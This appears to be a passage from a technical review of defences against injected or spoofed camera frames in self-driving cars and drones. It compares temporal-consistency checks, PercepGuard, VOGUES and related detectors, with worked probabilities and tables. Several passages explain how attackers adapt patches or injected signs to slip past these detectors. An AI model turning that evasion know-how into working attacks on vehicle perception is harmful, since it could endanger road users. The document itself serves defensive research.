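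In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) turned the first two patterns into working rules for finding mistakes by object detectors, not attacks. The developer chooses a time T, and the software allows an object at most one transition, from absent to present or back, within any window of T seconds. If 1 stands for a detection and 0 for its absence, the sequence 0 0 1 1 1 has one transition and passes. The sequence 1 1 0 1 1 has two and breaks the "flicker" rule, which covers objects that disappear and come back. The sequence 0 1 1 0 0 also has two and breaks the "appear" rule, which covers objects that appear and then disappear.

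Kang and colleagues ran the rules on night-time video from a fixed street camera, using an object detector that had learned from still images. They then checked by hand a random sample of 50 cases flagged by each rule. The object detector had made a mistake in 96 per cent of the flicker cases and 88 per cent of the appear cases. The other cases were caused by errors in the code that decided which boxes belonged to the same vehicle. Because the sample had only 50 appear cases, the true figure for that rule could plausibly be anywhere from about 76 to 94 per cent. They did not report how many mistakes the rules missed.

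Some of the mistaken boxes that the rules for this video caught had high confidence scores, up to around the 94th percentile of all boxes, so a developer could not have removed them by discarding low-confidence detections. Filtering by confidence would probably miss injected images too, since a clear photograph of a stop sign should also get a high score.

For detecting attacks, however, the precision figures are unfavourable. Nobody had tampered with the street video, so all 100 sampled cases would have been false alarms for an injection detector. With the 95 per cent detector described earlier, the chance of a detection, a miss and another detection in three successive frames is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.045. At 20 Hz, one real sign would trigger a strict flicker rule nearly once a second.

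Better object detectors should reduce this problem. Kang and colleagues retrained their detector on 1,000 extra frames, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, with labels the software had corrected automatically. The detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. As flicker without interference becomes rarer, any flicker that does occur will be stronger evidence of interference. The flicker rule also needs a high enough frame rate. Kang and colleagues did not use it on a driving dataset with only two frames a second, because an object can enter and leave view between frames that far apart.

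*Data Management for ML-based Analytics and Beyond*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Kang, Guibas and colleagues), states the rules in frames. In traffic video at 30 frames a second, a box that appears in frames t and t + 2 should also appear in frame t + 1, and no box should last for only one frame. A fake sign that stays for three frames satisfies both rules.

The same paper describes Fixy, a system that learns what is normal from existing labels. A developer can give it features such as an object's size, speed and track length, and it ranks tracks by how unlikely they look. This approach suits run length better than a fixed minimum, because a normal run for a stop sign on a slow street is much longer than one for an oncoming car on a motorway. But Fixy, too, looks for errors in models and labels, and its creators did not test it on injected images.

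It is also unclear what a car should do once it has flagged an object. The paper cites the accident in which an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian. The software kept changing the pedestrian's classification between vehicle, bicycle and other, so it failed to predict the pedestrian's path. A car that ignored every unstable detection could ignore a real person.

### Waiting for an anomaly to last

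Li and Velipasalar (2020), in *Weighted Average Precision*, used consecutive frames in the opposite way. Their detector raises an alarm when an anomaly persists and treats a brief one as harmless, because the tracker will probably smooth it out.

For each frame, the system runs the object detector twice, once on the original picture and once on a copy with fewer shades of colour. An adversarial perturbation often stops working on the copy, so the two sets of boxes differ. The system reduces the difference to a single distance, D, in which small boxes count for less. It raises an alarm only if D exceeds a threshold, θ, in three frames in a row:

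alarm = [D₁ > θ] × [D₂ > θ] × [D₃ > θ]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, so one quiet frame cancels the alarm. (The printed formula uses the sign function, which gives −1 below the threshold. Two quiet frames would then multiply to +1 and could set off the alarm, which cannot be the intention.)

Li and Velipasalar inserted disturbed frames into driving videos and measured how often the system classified them correctly.

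| Disturbance | Accuracy from one frame | Accuracy from three frames |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated perturbation | 72.05% | 85.37% |
| Random noise | 69.50% | 74.61% |
| Changed brightness | 68.12% | 73.79% |

Waiting for three frames helped in every case, but accuracy alone does not show how the errors divide between missed attacks and false alarms. Reducing one usually increases the other. If a single-frame check flags 10 per cent of genuine frames and 80 per cent of disturbed ones, and its errors are independent, then requiring three flags in a row cuts false alarms to 0.1 per cent but also cuts detections to 51 per cent. A longer attack gives the system more chances to flag three frames in a row.

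The choice of three frames is also debatable. Li and Velipasalar reason that only an attack that outlasts the tracker's reserved age should count, which would mean 60 frames at the recommended setting for 30 frames a second. But they chose three because the attack by Jia and colleagues can succeed in three frames.

A persistence rule cannot catch an attack that the single-frame check misses in every frame. A photograph of a real stop sign contains no fragile perturbation for the colour reduction to destroy, so the object detector should find the sign in both versions of the frame. The distance then stays low, and no anomaly persists. Such a sign would also pass the flicker and appear rules if the attacker kept it in view continuously for longer than T.

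### How long must a fake object stay?

Some commercial systems react to very short runs. *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) showed that a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, could mistake a briefly displayed image for a real object. In *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues hid a stop sign in nine consecutive frames, or half a second, of a McDonald's advertisement. They played the advertisement on a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and drove a Tesla towards it on Autopilot. The car identified the sign and stopped.

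*Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a report in *Wired*, says that an image shown for as little as 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for as little as an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye device. A 20 Hz camera would record about eight frames in the first case and two or three in the second. The cameras filmed a real screen, so this was not frame injection, but the results show how few detections a commercial system may need before it reacts.

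They are hard to reconcile with the 52 to 105 frames that Peri and Wool consider necessary. That range corresponds to 2.58 to 5.25 seconds, a figure they took from a textbook on vehicle dynamics, so it presumably reflects how long a car takes to brake to a halt. A car travelling at 50 km/h would have to decelerate at about 5.4 m/s² to stop in the shorter time and about 2.6 m/s² to stop in the longer one. If the figure does reflect braking time, the sign would have to stay visible until the car stopped, because the software would otherwise release the brakes. But the Tesla in the demonstration still stopped after a sign that had lasted only half a second.

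The time needed to trigger braking therefore differs from the time needed to complete a stop, by an amount that depends on the car's software. Run length is a more promising sign of an attack when the car commits to stopping after half a second, because a short fake run is then enough. If the car keeps checking for the sign, the attacker needs a long run, which looks normal. For example, a car that passes a real stop sign at a steady 50 km/h has it in view for 3.6 seconds, or 72 frames, if the camera can recognise the sign from 50 metres away, and for 43 frames if recognition begins at 30 metres. A fake run of 52 frames falls between the two.

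Setting a minimum run length has a drawback even against short attacks. Nobody can tell that a run is short until it ends, and by then the car may have started to brake. To prevent this, the car would have to delay its reaction to every sign, including real ones. A wait of ten frames at 20 Hz takes half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres, and an attacker can get around it by sending an eleventh frame.

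This may be why *Phantom of the ADAS*, which introduced the split-second attacks, does not use duration to detect them. Its countermeasure combines four small neural networks that judge an object's light, context, surface and depth. It caught 99.4 per cent of phantoms with no false alarms. But those tests used projections and images on screens. A photograph of a real sign, inserted directly into the video, might look more authentic by some of these measures.

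A search found no published tests of run length alone as a detector of injected frames. A useful test would measure how long genuine signs and lights stay detected at different speeds, then report how many of them a given minimum run length would flag. Peri and Wool measured runs for a different purpose, to count how many false frames in a row could get past their active defence.

### The probability of an unbroken run

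Requiring a long run of detections still helps the defender if each false frame has its own chance of failing. Let p be the probability that one false frame succeeds, and suppose for now that the frames are independent. The probability that r frames in a row all succeed is then pʳ. If a detector catches each false frame with a probability of only 0.1, then p is 0.9, and the probability that all 52 frames escape is 0.9⁵², or about 0.004, so even this weak detector would stop about 99.6 per cent of attacks.

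Hiding a real object is harder than adding a false one because the attack has to succeed on more frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, with the settings that Jia and colleagues cite, the attacker has to suppress 60 consecutive detections before the tracker drops an existing object, but needs only six consecutive false detections to create a new track. An attack that works on 98 per cent of frames has a 0.30 probability of succeeding 60 times in a row and a 0.89 probability of succeeding six times in a row.

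An attacker may also be able to try again. If a failed frame merely interrupts the run, the attacker can keep sending frames until r of them succeed in succession. To work out the expected number of frames, E(r), imagine that the attacker has just reached r − 1 successes in a row, which took E(r − 1) frames on average. The next frame either completes the run, with probability p, or sends the attacker back to the beginning:

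E(r) = E(r − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) · E(r)

Solving for E(r) gives (E(r − 1) + 1)/p. Since E(0) is zero, repeating the step produces a sum:

E(r) = 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pʳ

For a fair coin, this gives an average of two tosses to get one head and six to get two heads in a row. Peri and Wool's printed formula starts the sum one term earlier, at 1/p⁰, so it gives three tosses and seven. The mistake adds one frame to the expected total, which is a twentieth of a second at 20 Hz and makes no practical difference.

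The value of p makes an enormous difference, as the table shows for a run of 52 frames.

| Chance that one false frame succeeds | Chance that a given 52 all succeed | Expected frames until 52 succeed in a row | Time at 20 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 9 × 10¹⁵ | 14 million years |
| 0.75 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 12.6 million | 7 days |
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 2,385 | 2 minutes |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 69 | 3.4 seconds |

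The last two columns apply only if the car does not respond to failures. This is a fair assumption when a failure only means that the object detector did not recognise the sign in that frame. If a failure sets off an alarm and the car stops relying on the camera, the attacker gets one attempt, and only the second column applies.

A further formula gives the probability of at least one run of r successes somewhere within n frames. With q = 1 − p, it is:

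P(n, r) = 1 − β(n, r) + pʳ · β(n − r, r)

β(n, r) = Σₗ (−1)ˡ · C(n − lr, l) · (q · pʳ)ˡ

The sum goes from l = 0 to n/(r + 1), rounded down, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If p is 0.9 and the attacker injects frames for ten seconds (n = 200), the probability of a run of at least 52 is about 6.5 per cent.

Peri and Wool cite J. V. Uspensky's 1937 textbook on probability for this formula, but they print the binomial as C(n, n − lr) instead of C(n − lr, l). The error shows up with two coin tosses, where the probability of at least one head is 0.75. With C(n − lr, l), β(2, 1) is 0.75 and β(1, 1) is 1, so the formula gives 1 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.75. With the printed version, β(2, 1) is 0.5 and the formula gives 1, which would make a head certain. The error may be only typographical, but anyone who programs the formula from the paper will get wrong probabilities.

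All of this depends on detections being independent from frame to frame, which is a poor assumption for most checks on image content because successive forged frames look alike. Peri and Wool found that even with their active defence, which changes the frame width at random, undetected runs of exactly two frames were the most common, probably because the check accepts either of the last two widths it requested.

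Frame comparison falls even further short of 52 independent chances to catch the attack, because it tests only the first and last transitions. If the detector catches each transition with a probability of 0.1, the attack goes undetected with a probability of 0.9², or 0.81. If the car stops before the second transition, that probability rises to 0.9, however many frames the run contains.

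## Does the detected object move as a real one would?

A fake sign can stay in view for a normal length of time but move in a way that no real sign could. As a car approaches a real sign, the sign grows and drifts towards the edge of the picture at a rate that depends on the car's speed. A detector can check whether a track follows this pattern. Unlike most comparisons of neighbouring frames, this check can produce evidence throughout an attack, because a badly placed fake moves wrongly for as long as it is in view.

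### How fast a sign should grow

In the simplest model of a camera, an object's width in the picture is:

w = f · S / d

Here w is the object's width in the image in pixels, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, S is the object's real width and d is its distance from the camera. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stop sign 0.75 metres wide, and its camera has a focal length of 1,500 pixels. At 50 metres, the sign appears 1,500 × 0.75 / 50 = 22.5 pixels wide. It appears 32 pixels wide after one second and 56 after two.

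The sign's horizontal distance from the centre of the picture changes in the same proportion. If the road is straight and the sign stands 3 metres to one side of the camera's path, this distance is always four times the sign's width in the picture. The table compares this sign with one that an attacker pastes into the same part of every frame at a constant width of 32 pixels. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from a published test.

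| Time | Distance to real sign | Width of real sign | Real sign's distance from centre of picture | Width of pasted sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 22.5 pixels | 90 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 1 s | 35 m | 32 pixels | 129 pixels | 32 pixels |
| 2 s | 20 m | 56 pixels | 225 pixels | 32 pixels |

A real sign of this size is 32 pixels wide only when it is 35 metres away. The pasted sign therefore seems to stay 35 metres ahead while the car drives 30 metres, as if it were on the back of another vehicle.

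A detector can run this test without knowing the distance. Dividing 1 by the width of the real sign gives 0.0444, 0.0311 and 0.0178 for the three rows, a fall of 0.0133 each second. At a constant speed v, the fall per second is always v/(f · S), so the car's speed reveals the sign's real width:

S = v / (f × fall per second) = 15 / (1,500 × 0.0133) = 0.75 m

Road signs come in standard sizes, so an implausible calculated width is evidence of forgery. Suppose an attacker takes a clip of a real sign, filmed with a similar camera from a car travelling at 10 m/s, and inserts it into the video from a car travelling at 15 m/s. The sign grows smoothly in the image, but too slowly for the second car's speed, and the formula gives a width of about 1.13 metres.

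A real sign keeps growing in the image while the car brakes, but more slowly. Peri and Wool expect an attack to need at least 2.58 seconds to stop a car. A car that brakes evenly from 15 m/s to a halt in that time travels about 19 metres, so a real sign that was 50 metres away at the start would grow from 22.5 to 37 pixels.

However, the test takes time. In the first quarter of a second, the distant sign grows by less than two pixels, and an object detector's boxes can easily vary by that much. The test also doesn't work while the car is stationary, because a real sign then stays the same size too. Real road signs on a moving lorry would also fail the test.

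### PercepGuard: guessing the class from the boxes

Cars and pedestrians move less predictably than signs, so a developer would struggle to write a formula for how each moves. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a neural network to learn these movements from driving video. The system, PercepGuard, looks for misclassification attacks, in which a real object gets the wrong label. For example, an attacker might display a calculated pattern on the back of a car so that the vehicle behind detects a person on the motorway and brakes hard.

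PercepGuard uses only the object's track, not the pixels. For each new frame, it takes four numbers that describe the object's box: the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its height and its width. A recurrent network combines these numbers with its memory of the previous boxes. A final layer turns the result into a probability for each class, such as 78 per cent for a car and 5 per cent for a person. Once the track is long enough, PercepGuard compares the most probable class with the object detector's label and raises an alarm if they differ.

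This can work because the boxes around different kinds of objects differ in shape and movement. A car ahead tends to stay near the middle of the picture, in a box that is often wider than it is tall. A pedestrian on the pavement has a tall, narrow box that drifts to one side as the camera approaches. If the object detector reports a person but the box is wide and stays in the middle, the network will probably classify the object as a car.

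Man and colleagues trained the network on real American driving videos with five classes: bicycles, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. On test videos without attacks, it disagreed with the correct class for 5 per cent of objects. This false alarm rate is per tracked object, not per frame, so a car that passed 200 such objects in an hour would raise about ten false alarms. Because of such errors, Man and colleagues recommend that PercepGuard report an anomaly to the planning software instead of instructing it to ignore the object.

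They also found that accuracy levelled off after four or five frames, which they equate with 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had only five frames a second, so the five boxes in the test covered most of a second. At 30 frames a second, five boxes would show far less movement, and PercepGuard might need more than five.

### Attackers who know about the check

In the main tests, the attacker added a calculated patch to each frame to make the detector label a car as a person. PercepGuard caught more than 99 per cent of these attacks when the attacker did not know about it. An attacker who knew how it worked could design a patch that changed both the label and the box, for example by making a wide box tall and narrow. Against such patches, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to about 86 per cent at the largest patch size.

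Man and colleagues responded by also giving the network the car's own speed and its speed relative to the object. If the car is travelling at 40 miles an hour and an object stays the same distance ahead, the object cannot be a pedestrian, whatever the shape of its box. The detection rate rose to 99 per cent, but that figure comes from a driving simulator and the earlier, lower one from real video, so the speed data may not account for the whole improvement.

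The table shows how the result depends on what an informed attacker can change. The patch measures 60 by 60 pixels in a 416 by 416 picture.

| What the attacker alters | Speed data used | Video | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the object | No | Real | 85.67% |
| Most of the picture except the sky | No | Real | 42.35% |
| Patch on the object | Yes | Simulated | 99.35% |
| Most of the picture except the sky | Yes | Simulated | 96.91% |
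| Patch and the car's speed sensor | Yes | Simulated | 85.26% |
| Patch, speed sensor and laser scanner | Yes | Simulated | 72.74% |

The car's own speed matters more than its speed relative to the object, because the network can already estimate relative speed from how quickly the object's box grows. When the attacker faked the laser scanner's data but left the speed sensor alone, PercepGuard still caught 98 per cent of attacks.

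Man and colleagues also tested PercepGuard with real vehicles in a parking garage and on a campus street. They displayed patterns and photographs on a 40-inch screen mounted on a truck, or projected them onto the truck from the car behind. Using speed data, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. It missed two pictures of people because both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a normal speed for a pedestrian. With 45 attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be between about 85 and 99 per cent.

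### Would PercepGuard notice an injected sign?

Man and colleagues exclude attackers who alter the camera's data digitally. They reason that such an attacker could probably also change the object detector's results or the car's decisions, and they leave that problem to systems that detect network intrusions. In the attack that Peri and Wool describe, however, the attacker controls the camera's images but not the software that processes them. PercepGuard might therefore help against injected frames, but this is an inference from tests of other attacks.

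The road tests provide the best evidence for it. Some of the pictures on the truck were stop signs, and PercepGuard caught every one that the object detector recognised. Man and colleagues explain that a stop sign should not be moving. A sign on a truck that the car is following stays roughly the same size, like the pasted sign in the example above. The version of PercepGuard in these tests was trained on simulated video that included traffic signs. The version trained on real video had no class for signs, so its 5 per cent false alarm rate does not show how often it would flag a real sign.

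PercepGuard also doesn't need to find calculated noise, which an injected photograph may lack. Man and colleagues compared it with NIC, an earlier detector that looks for unusual activity inside an image classifier, and found that NIC could not detect attacks that used ordinary photographs.

Man and colleagues estimate that defeating the basic version on the road would require a 120-inch screen costing perhaps $40,000 or, in daylight, a $375,000 projector. Someone who can write to the video stream needs neither and can change every pixel. In the closest test to this, the attacker could alter most of the picture, and the basic version caught only 42 per cent of attacks. Speed data helped greatly, provided the attacker could not fake it too.

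PercepGuard also determines only which class fits a track best. The clip filmed at 10 m/s implies a sign about 1.13 metres wide, which the geometric test could reject. But PercepGuard might well accept the clip, because its boxes still look more like a sign's than a car's or a pedestrian's.

### VOGUES: checking an object's parts

A false track can also be normal for its class. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) tested PercepGuard on attacks that moved a vehicle's box 200 pixels to the left or right, as if the vehicle were changing lanes. PercepGuard caught none of them, because real cars change lanes.

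VOGUES checks whether an object's parts have moved with its box. It isolates each object in the picture and finds its parts, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers. It then draws a box around each set of parts and compares it with the tracker's boxes. Two boxes match if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover. Tracked objects and sets of parts must match one to one. If an attacker shifts a pedestrian's box to the left, it no longer contains the head and limbs, so the tracker's box and the box around the parts are both left unmatched.

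A second network checks how the parts move over time. It is meant to catch attackers who try to move the parts along with the box, which tends to produce impossible postures.

Muller and colleagues report that VOGUES caught 96.78 per cent of attacks on average, with a false alarm rate of 3.29 per cent. That false alarm rate is doubtful, because they also give rates of 1.78 per cent for driving and 2.98 per cent for surveillance, and an overall rate cannot be higher than both. Weighting the two by their numbers of samples gives about 2.3 per cent. VOGUES ran at 23 frames a second on a laptop, just fast enough for a 20 Hz camera.

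To escape VOGUES, an attacker had to alter the picture about 50 per cent more strongly than before. The average pixel then differed from the original by 127 brightness levels out of 255. Muller and colleagues argue that people would notice such a pattern on the road. But if the attacker injects the altered frames directly, people in the car see nothing unusual because they aren't watching the camera's video.

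VOGUES is a poor defence against an added sign. Muller and colleagues state that it cannot detect attacks that create objects, because a created object can look real even to a person. VOGUES detects disagreements between two analyses of the same picture, and a well-made false picture may not cause any. For example, a photograph of a stop sign has all the parts of a stop sign. If an attacker replaces a pedestrian with a picture of empty road, the pedestrian's head and limbs disappear too, so VOGUES would have nothing left to match.

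### Comparing movement with appearance

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence more closely. The system predicts an object's class once from its appearance and once from its movement, which it describes by the object's position, dimensions, velocity and acceleration. It also separates the smooth trend from rapid jitter, because a patch that fools an object detector often makes the detector's bounding boxes shake.

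The system then measures how far the two predictions disagree:

E = Σ (Pₘ − Pₐ) · ln(Pₘ / Pₐ)

Here Pₘ is the probability of a class according to movement, Pₐ is its probability according to appearance, and the sum covers all classes. Suppose there are only two classes, cars and people. If the probability of a car is 0.9 according to movement and 0.8 according to appearance, E is about 0.08. If the probability according to appearance drops to 0.1, E rises to about 3.5. Liu and colleagues set the alarm threshold at 0.2. When E exceeds it, the system replaces the label based on appearance with the one based on movement.

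On one set of driving recordings with large simulated patches, the system detected 93.5 per cent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 4.1 per cent. It restored the correct label in 92.1 per cent of cases. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already combined an object's movement with its texture and its interactions with other objects. In the same test, it detected 91.5 per cent of attacks, with a false alarm rate of 8.8 per cent, and took 42 milliseconds per frame, compared with 19 for the new system.

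PercepGuard did much worse in this comparison than in its creators' own tests. It caught 86.3 per cent of attacks, and its false alarm rate was 23.6 per cent instead of 5 per cent. A model that has learned how objects move in one set of videos may therefore need retraining, or at least adjustment, before it works on another.

The new system also performed worse against attackers who knew about it. The most effective attack adjusted the patch until the predictions from movement and appearance agreed on the wrong label. The detection rate fell to 76.1 per cent, and the false alarm rate rose to 12.5 per cent.

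Liu and colleagues assume that an object's movement is harder to fake than its appearance. This is reasonable for a patch on a real car, because the patch has to move with the car, but much less so for frame injection, where the attacker can put the object anywhere in each frame. A clear photograph of a sign may also produce steady boxes, without the jitter that helps to expose a patch. The system could not correct the label of an invented object, because it can only choose between bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks, and has no option for "nothing is there". Liu and colleagues tested only patches and projected patterns, so their results do not show how well the system would detect an injected object.

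### Objects without a past

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) also applies the idea to LiDAR, which measures distances to surrounding objects with lasers. The system uses earlier scans to predict what should occupy each part of the current one. If the object detector reports a car where the prediction shows mostly background, the system flags it. This can expose a fake in its first frame, whereas PercepGuard needs several boxes.

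The system caught more than 98 per cent of fake cars that appeared a few metres ahead. It caught only 57 per cent of fake pedestrians with one object detector and 47 per cent with another, partly because the prediction model often failed to recognise pedestrians. You and your colleagues inserted each fake into a single scan and left longer attacks to future work. In a longer attack, the system might start to predict the fake, as EVENT probably would.

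### FlyTrap: a false track that looks natural

In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether an attacker could give a track the right shape and movement. They attacked drones that follow a person at a constant distance. Such a drone judges distance by the size of the person's box, using the same relation as in the stop-sign example. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size.

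The attacker opens an umbrella printed with a calculated pattern. The drone's tracker then locks onto a small part of the pattern as if it were the whole person. If the tracker's box shrinks to half its proper size, the drone can move in to about half its original distance, where the attacker may be able to catch it with a net.

The first version of the attack produced boxes with unnatural shapes or movements, and PercepGuard raised an alarm in 60.7 per cent of cases. Xie and colleagues then designed the pattern to produce a tall, narrow box like a person's, which shrank gradually as if the person were walking away. PercepGuard's alarm rate fell to 2.8 per cent. The extra requirement barely weakened the attack, whose average success score against one tracker fell from 78.7 to 76.8 per cent.

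Xie and colleagues point out that 2.8 per cent is below PercepGuard's published false alarm rate of 5 per cent. But that rate comes from driving videos with many kinds of objects. On their own drone videos, which show one person at a time, PercepGuard raised false alarms in only 0.7 per cent of cases. The attack therefore caused alarms about four times as often as normal video, though still in less than 3 per cent of cases. The attackers in this test knew exactly how the tracker worked.

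VOGUES did better, but its result is harder to interpret. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 per cent for the original attack to 52.4 per cent for a version designed to evade it. An ordinary umbrella caused alarms in 66.3 per cent of cases, so the umbrella itself may have caused many of the alarms during the attacks. Xie and colleagues also had to rebuild and retrain one of VOGUES's models because its creators had not released it.

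Xie and colleagues argue that similar methods would defeat a wider group of defences. One is *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to detect false sensor data. As Xie and colleagues describe it, PhyScout follows distinctive points inside each box and uses the vehicle's motion to reconstruct them in three dimensions. This is close to the geometric test for a stop sign, and it covers objects that appear from nowhere as well as wrong labels. Xie and colleagues suggest that an attacker could build suitable false points into the pattern, but they did not test this.

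FlyTrap's pattern has to work through a real lens, from different distances and angles, and on a person the attacker may not have filmed before. An attacker who injects frames can instead choose the false object's size and position in each one. To pass the geometric test, this attacker would need a good estimate of the car's speed and would have to enlarge the sign to match. In the example above, the sign would have to grow by about 1.5 per cent per frame at 50 metres and 4 per cent at 20 metres.

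## How well do these checks catch injected images?

Nobody appears to have tested the movement checks against signs injected into a car's video. The main evidence for the simpler comparisons of neighbouring frames comes from Peri and Wool, who inserted a stop sign and a red light into 110,000 pairs of genuine driving frames. Their detectors caught most full-frame injections but did badly against small patches.

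### The test on pairs of frames

Peri and Wool scored the colour-histogram check and the optical-flow check. They did not score the MSE check, which looks for repeated images and would have found none in a test with only one forged frame per pair.

They recorded 10,000 of the pairs with their own test car on the streets around their university, during daylight in spring. The other 100,000 came from BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos that covers day and night and many kinds of weather. They took 100 pairs from each of 1,000 videos and enlarged the frames from 1,280 by 760 pixels to match their camera's 1,936 by 1,216.

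Peri and Wool used the detectors to score each pair of frames twice, first with both frames genuine and then with all or part of the second frame forged. For any threshold, the first set of scores gives the false alarm rate and the second set gives the misdetection rate. Only the second frame is forged, so each forged pair represents the start of an attack, when a continuity check is most likely to detect it.

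The table gives their verdicts. They plotted complete error curves but put numbers on only a few points in the text.

| Injection | Check | Own recordings | BDD100K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full frame | Histogram | Stop sign: no errors. Red light: under 1% missed only with more than 5% false alarms | Low error rates |
| Full frame | Optical flow | Low error rates | Low error rates |
| Stripe | Histogram | Acceptable | Acceptable |
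| Stripe | Optical flow | Very poor | Very poor |
| Patch | Histogram | Stop sign: works, but less accurately than for stripes | No better than guessing |
| Patch | Optical flow | No verdict | No better than guessing |

The red light was harder to catch than the stop sign, even when the whole frame was false. Peri and Wool call it stealthier but don't explain why. One possible reason is that their red-light photograph happened to have colours closer to those of the streets where they drove.

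Stripes defeated the optical flow check because Peri and Wool put them at the top of the frame, where the check had few corners to follow. A false band there hardly changed the average error. A stripe across the middle of the picture, over buildings and parked cars, would replace more corners and might be easier to catch, but the attacker chooses where to put the stripe. Its height in the frame matters much less to the histogram check, which ignores position.

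Both checks did no better than guessing at detecting patches on BDD100K. The histogram check did better with the stop-sign patch on Peri and Wool's own recordings, probably because neighbouring frames differ less in steady daylight, so a small change in colour stands out more.

Both checks also miss a clue that patch injection leaves. The attacker copies a band from the previous genuine frame, so outside the patch, the first forged band is identical to the same band in that frame, without the usual differences from sensor noise. MSE calculated over the whole frame would fall by only about a tenth, but MSE calculated separately for each band would drop almost to zero. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would help only with the first forged band, because the second comes from a later camera frame and differs from the first by a normal amount. An attacker could also hide the clue in the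 first band by adding faint noise.

### The attack on the test car

Peri and Wool also ran all seven detectors together during the live attack described earlier, in which they stopped the test car's camera and repeatedly sent one image of a stop sign. The camera normally ran at 10 Hz in this test. The object detector reported the false sign in two stretches of about 50 frames. The table compares the seven detectors' alerts.

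| Check | When it raised an alert |
|---|---|
| Picture format | Never |
| Frame number | At the end of the attack, and once falsely, after a lost packet |
| Timestamp | At the start and the end |
| Timestamp against an independent clock | While the false frames were arriving |
| MSE | Throughout the attack |
| Histogram | At the start and the end |
| Optical flow | At the start and the end |

Only the MSE check and the independent clock gave evidence in the middle of the attack, and an attacker could avoid both by sending a moving video at the right speed.

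Stopping the camera first also made the forgery cleaner. In *Convolutional Neural Network-based Intrusion Detection System for AVTP Streams*, Jeong, Jeon and colleagues (2021) left the camera running on a laboratory copy of a car's Ethernet network and repeatedly injected the 36 packets of one old video frame into the live stream. The receiver mostly displayed the false scene, but it was distorted and mixed with remnants of the real one. Their neural network classified packets rather than images, and caught more than 99 per cent of the injected packets. An image check might well have detected the distortion too, but they did not test one.

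Peri and Wool combined their detectors by raising an alarm whenever any of them did. This catches the most attacks but also accumulates the false alarms of every detector. If seven detectors each independently flag 1 per cent of genuine frames, the combination flags 6.8 per cent. In the live test, the lost packet that falsely triggered the frame-number check therefore triggered the combined alarm too, although it set off none of the image checks.

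### What false alarms cost

The histogram check had to flag more than 5 per cent of genuine pairs to miss fewer than 1 per cent of the full-frame red lights. At 20 Hz, a 5 per cent false alarm rate means one false alarm a second, or 3,600 an hour.

An obvious remedy is to wait for three alarms in a row. The formula for the expected length of a wait for a run, used earlier for the attacker's successes, works equally well for false alarms. With a false alarm rate of p, the average number of comparisons before three false alarms occur in a row is:

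E(3) = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³

For p = 0.05, this is 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 comparisons, or about seven minutes at 20 Hz.

| False alarm rate | Time between single false alarms | Time between runs of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 second | 7 minutes |
| 1% | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| 0.1% | 50 seconds | 1.6 years of driving |

Requiring three alarms in a row also removes nearly all the real detections, because a full-frame injection causes only a single jump at each end. The rule would detect a jump only if two false alarms fell right beside it. At a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of that is about 0.7 per cent for each jump.

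The figures in the last column also hold only if false alarms are independent, which is unlikely on the road. If the overall rate were still 5 per cent but each false alarm had a 50 per cent chance of being followed by another, as might happen in heavy rain, runs of three would begin about every eight seconds instead of every seven minutes.

Waiting can also be dangerous. Sahu and colleagues blurred one camera frame in every eleven, slightly less than twice a second, in a driving simulator. One driving system's score fell from 100 to 36, on a scale that combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. Another system's score fell from 74 to 70. The results come from a single route, but they suggest some systems can go wrong without a long run of bad frames. A single altered frame causes at most two abnormal comparisons in a row, with the frames before and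 after it, so a rule that requires three in a row would not detect it.

A better way to reduce false alarms might be to require the histogram and optical-flow checks to flag the same comparison. If each has a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm together once every 20 seconds. If each catches 99 per cent of full-frame injections, both will flag about 98 per cent of them. False alarms would fall by less in practice, because a burst of glare disturbs both measures. The combination would also miss most stripes, because optical flow misses them.

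The harm a false alarm does depends on how the car responds. A mistaken note in a log does almost none, but an unnecessary stop on a motorway could cause a crash. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to a detected attack by switching to a backup controller that brings it to a safe halt. This would be a poor choice against the thief whom Peri and Wool describe, who wants the car to stop, because a crude forgery that sets off the alarm would stop it just as safely as a convincing fake stop sign.

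### What causes false alarms on the road

A continuity check responds to any sudden change in the picture, and driving produces many. Peri and Wool did not report which genuine frame pairs their detectors flagged, but how each measure works suggests the likely causes of these false alarms.

One difficult case is a tunnel or dark underpass. The histogram check discards brightness, but colour becomes unreliable when a pixel is nearly black. A pixel with red, green and blue values of 2, 1 and 1 out of 255 counts as red. If noise changes the values to 1, 2 and 1, the pixel counts as green, with the same saturation as before. When a large part of the picture goes dark, many pixels move to different bins, although the car is still on the same road. The sudden change in brightness also disrupts optical flow.

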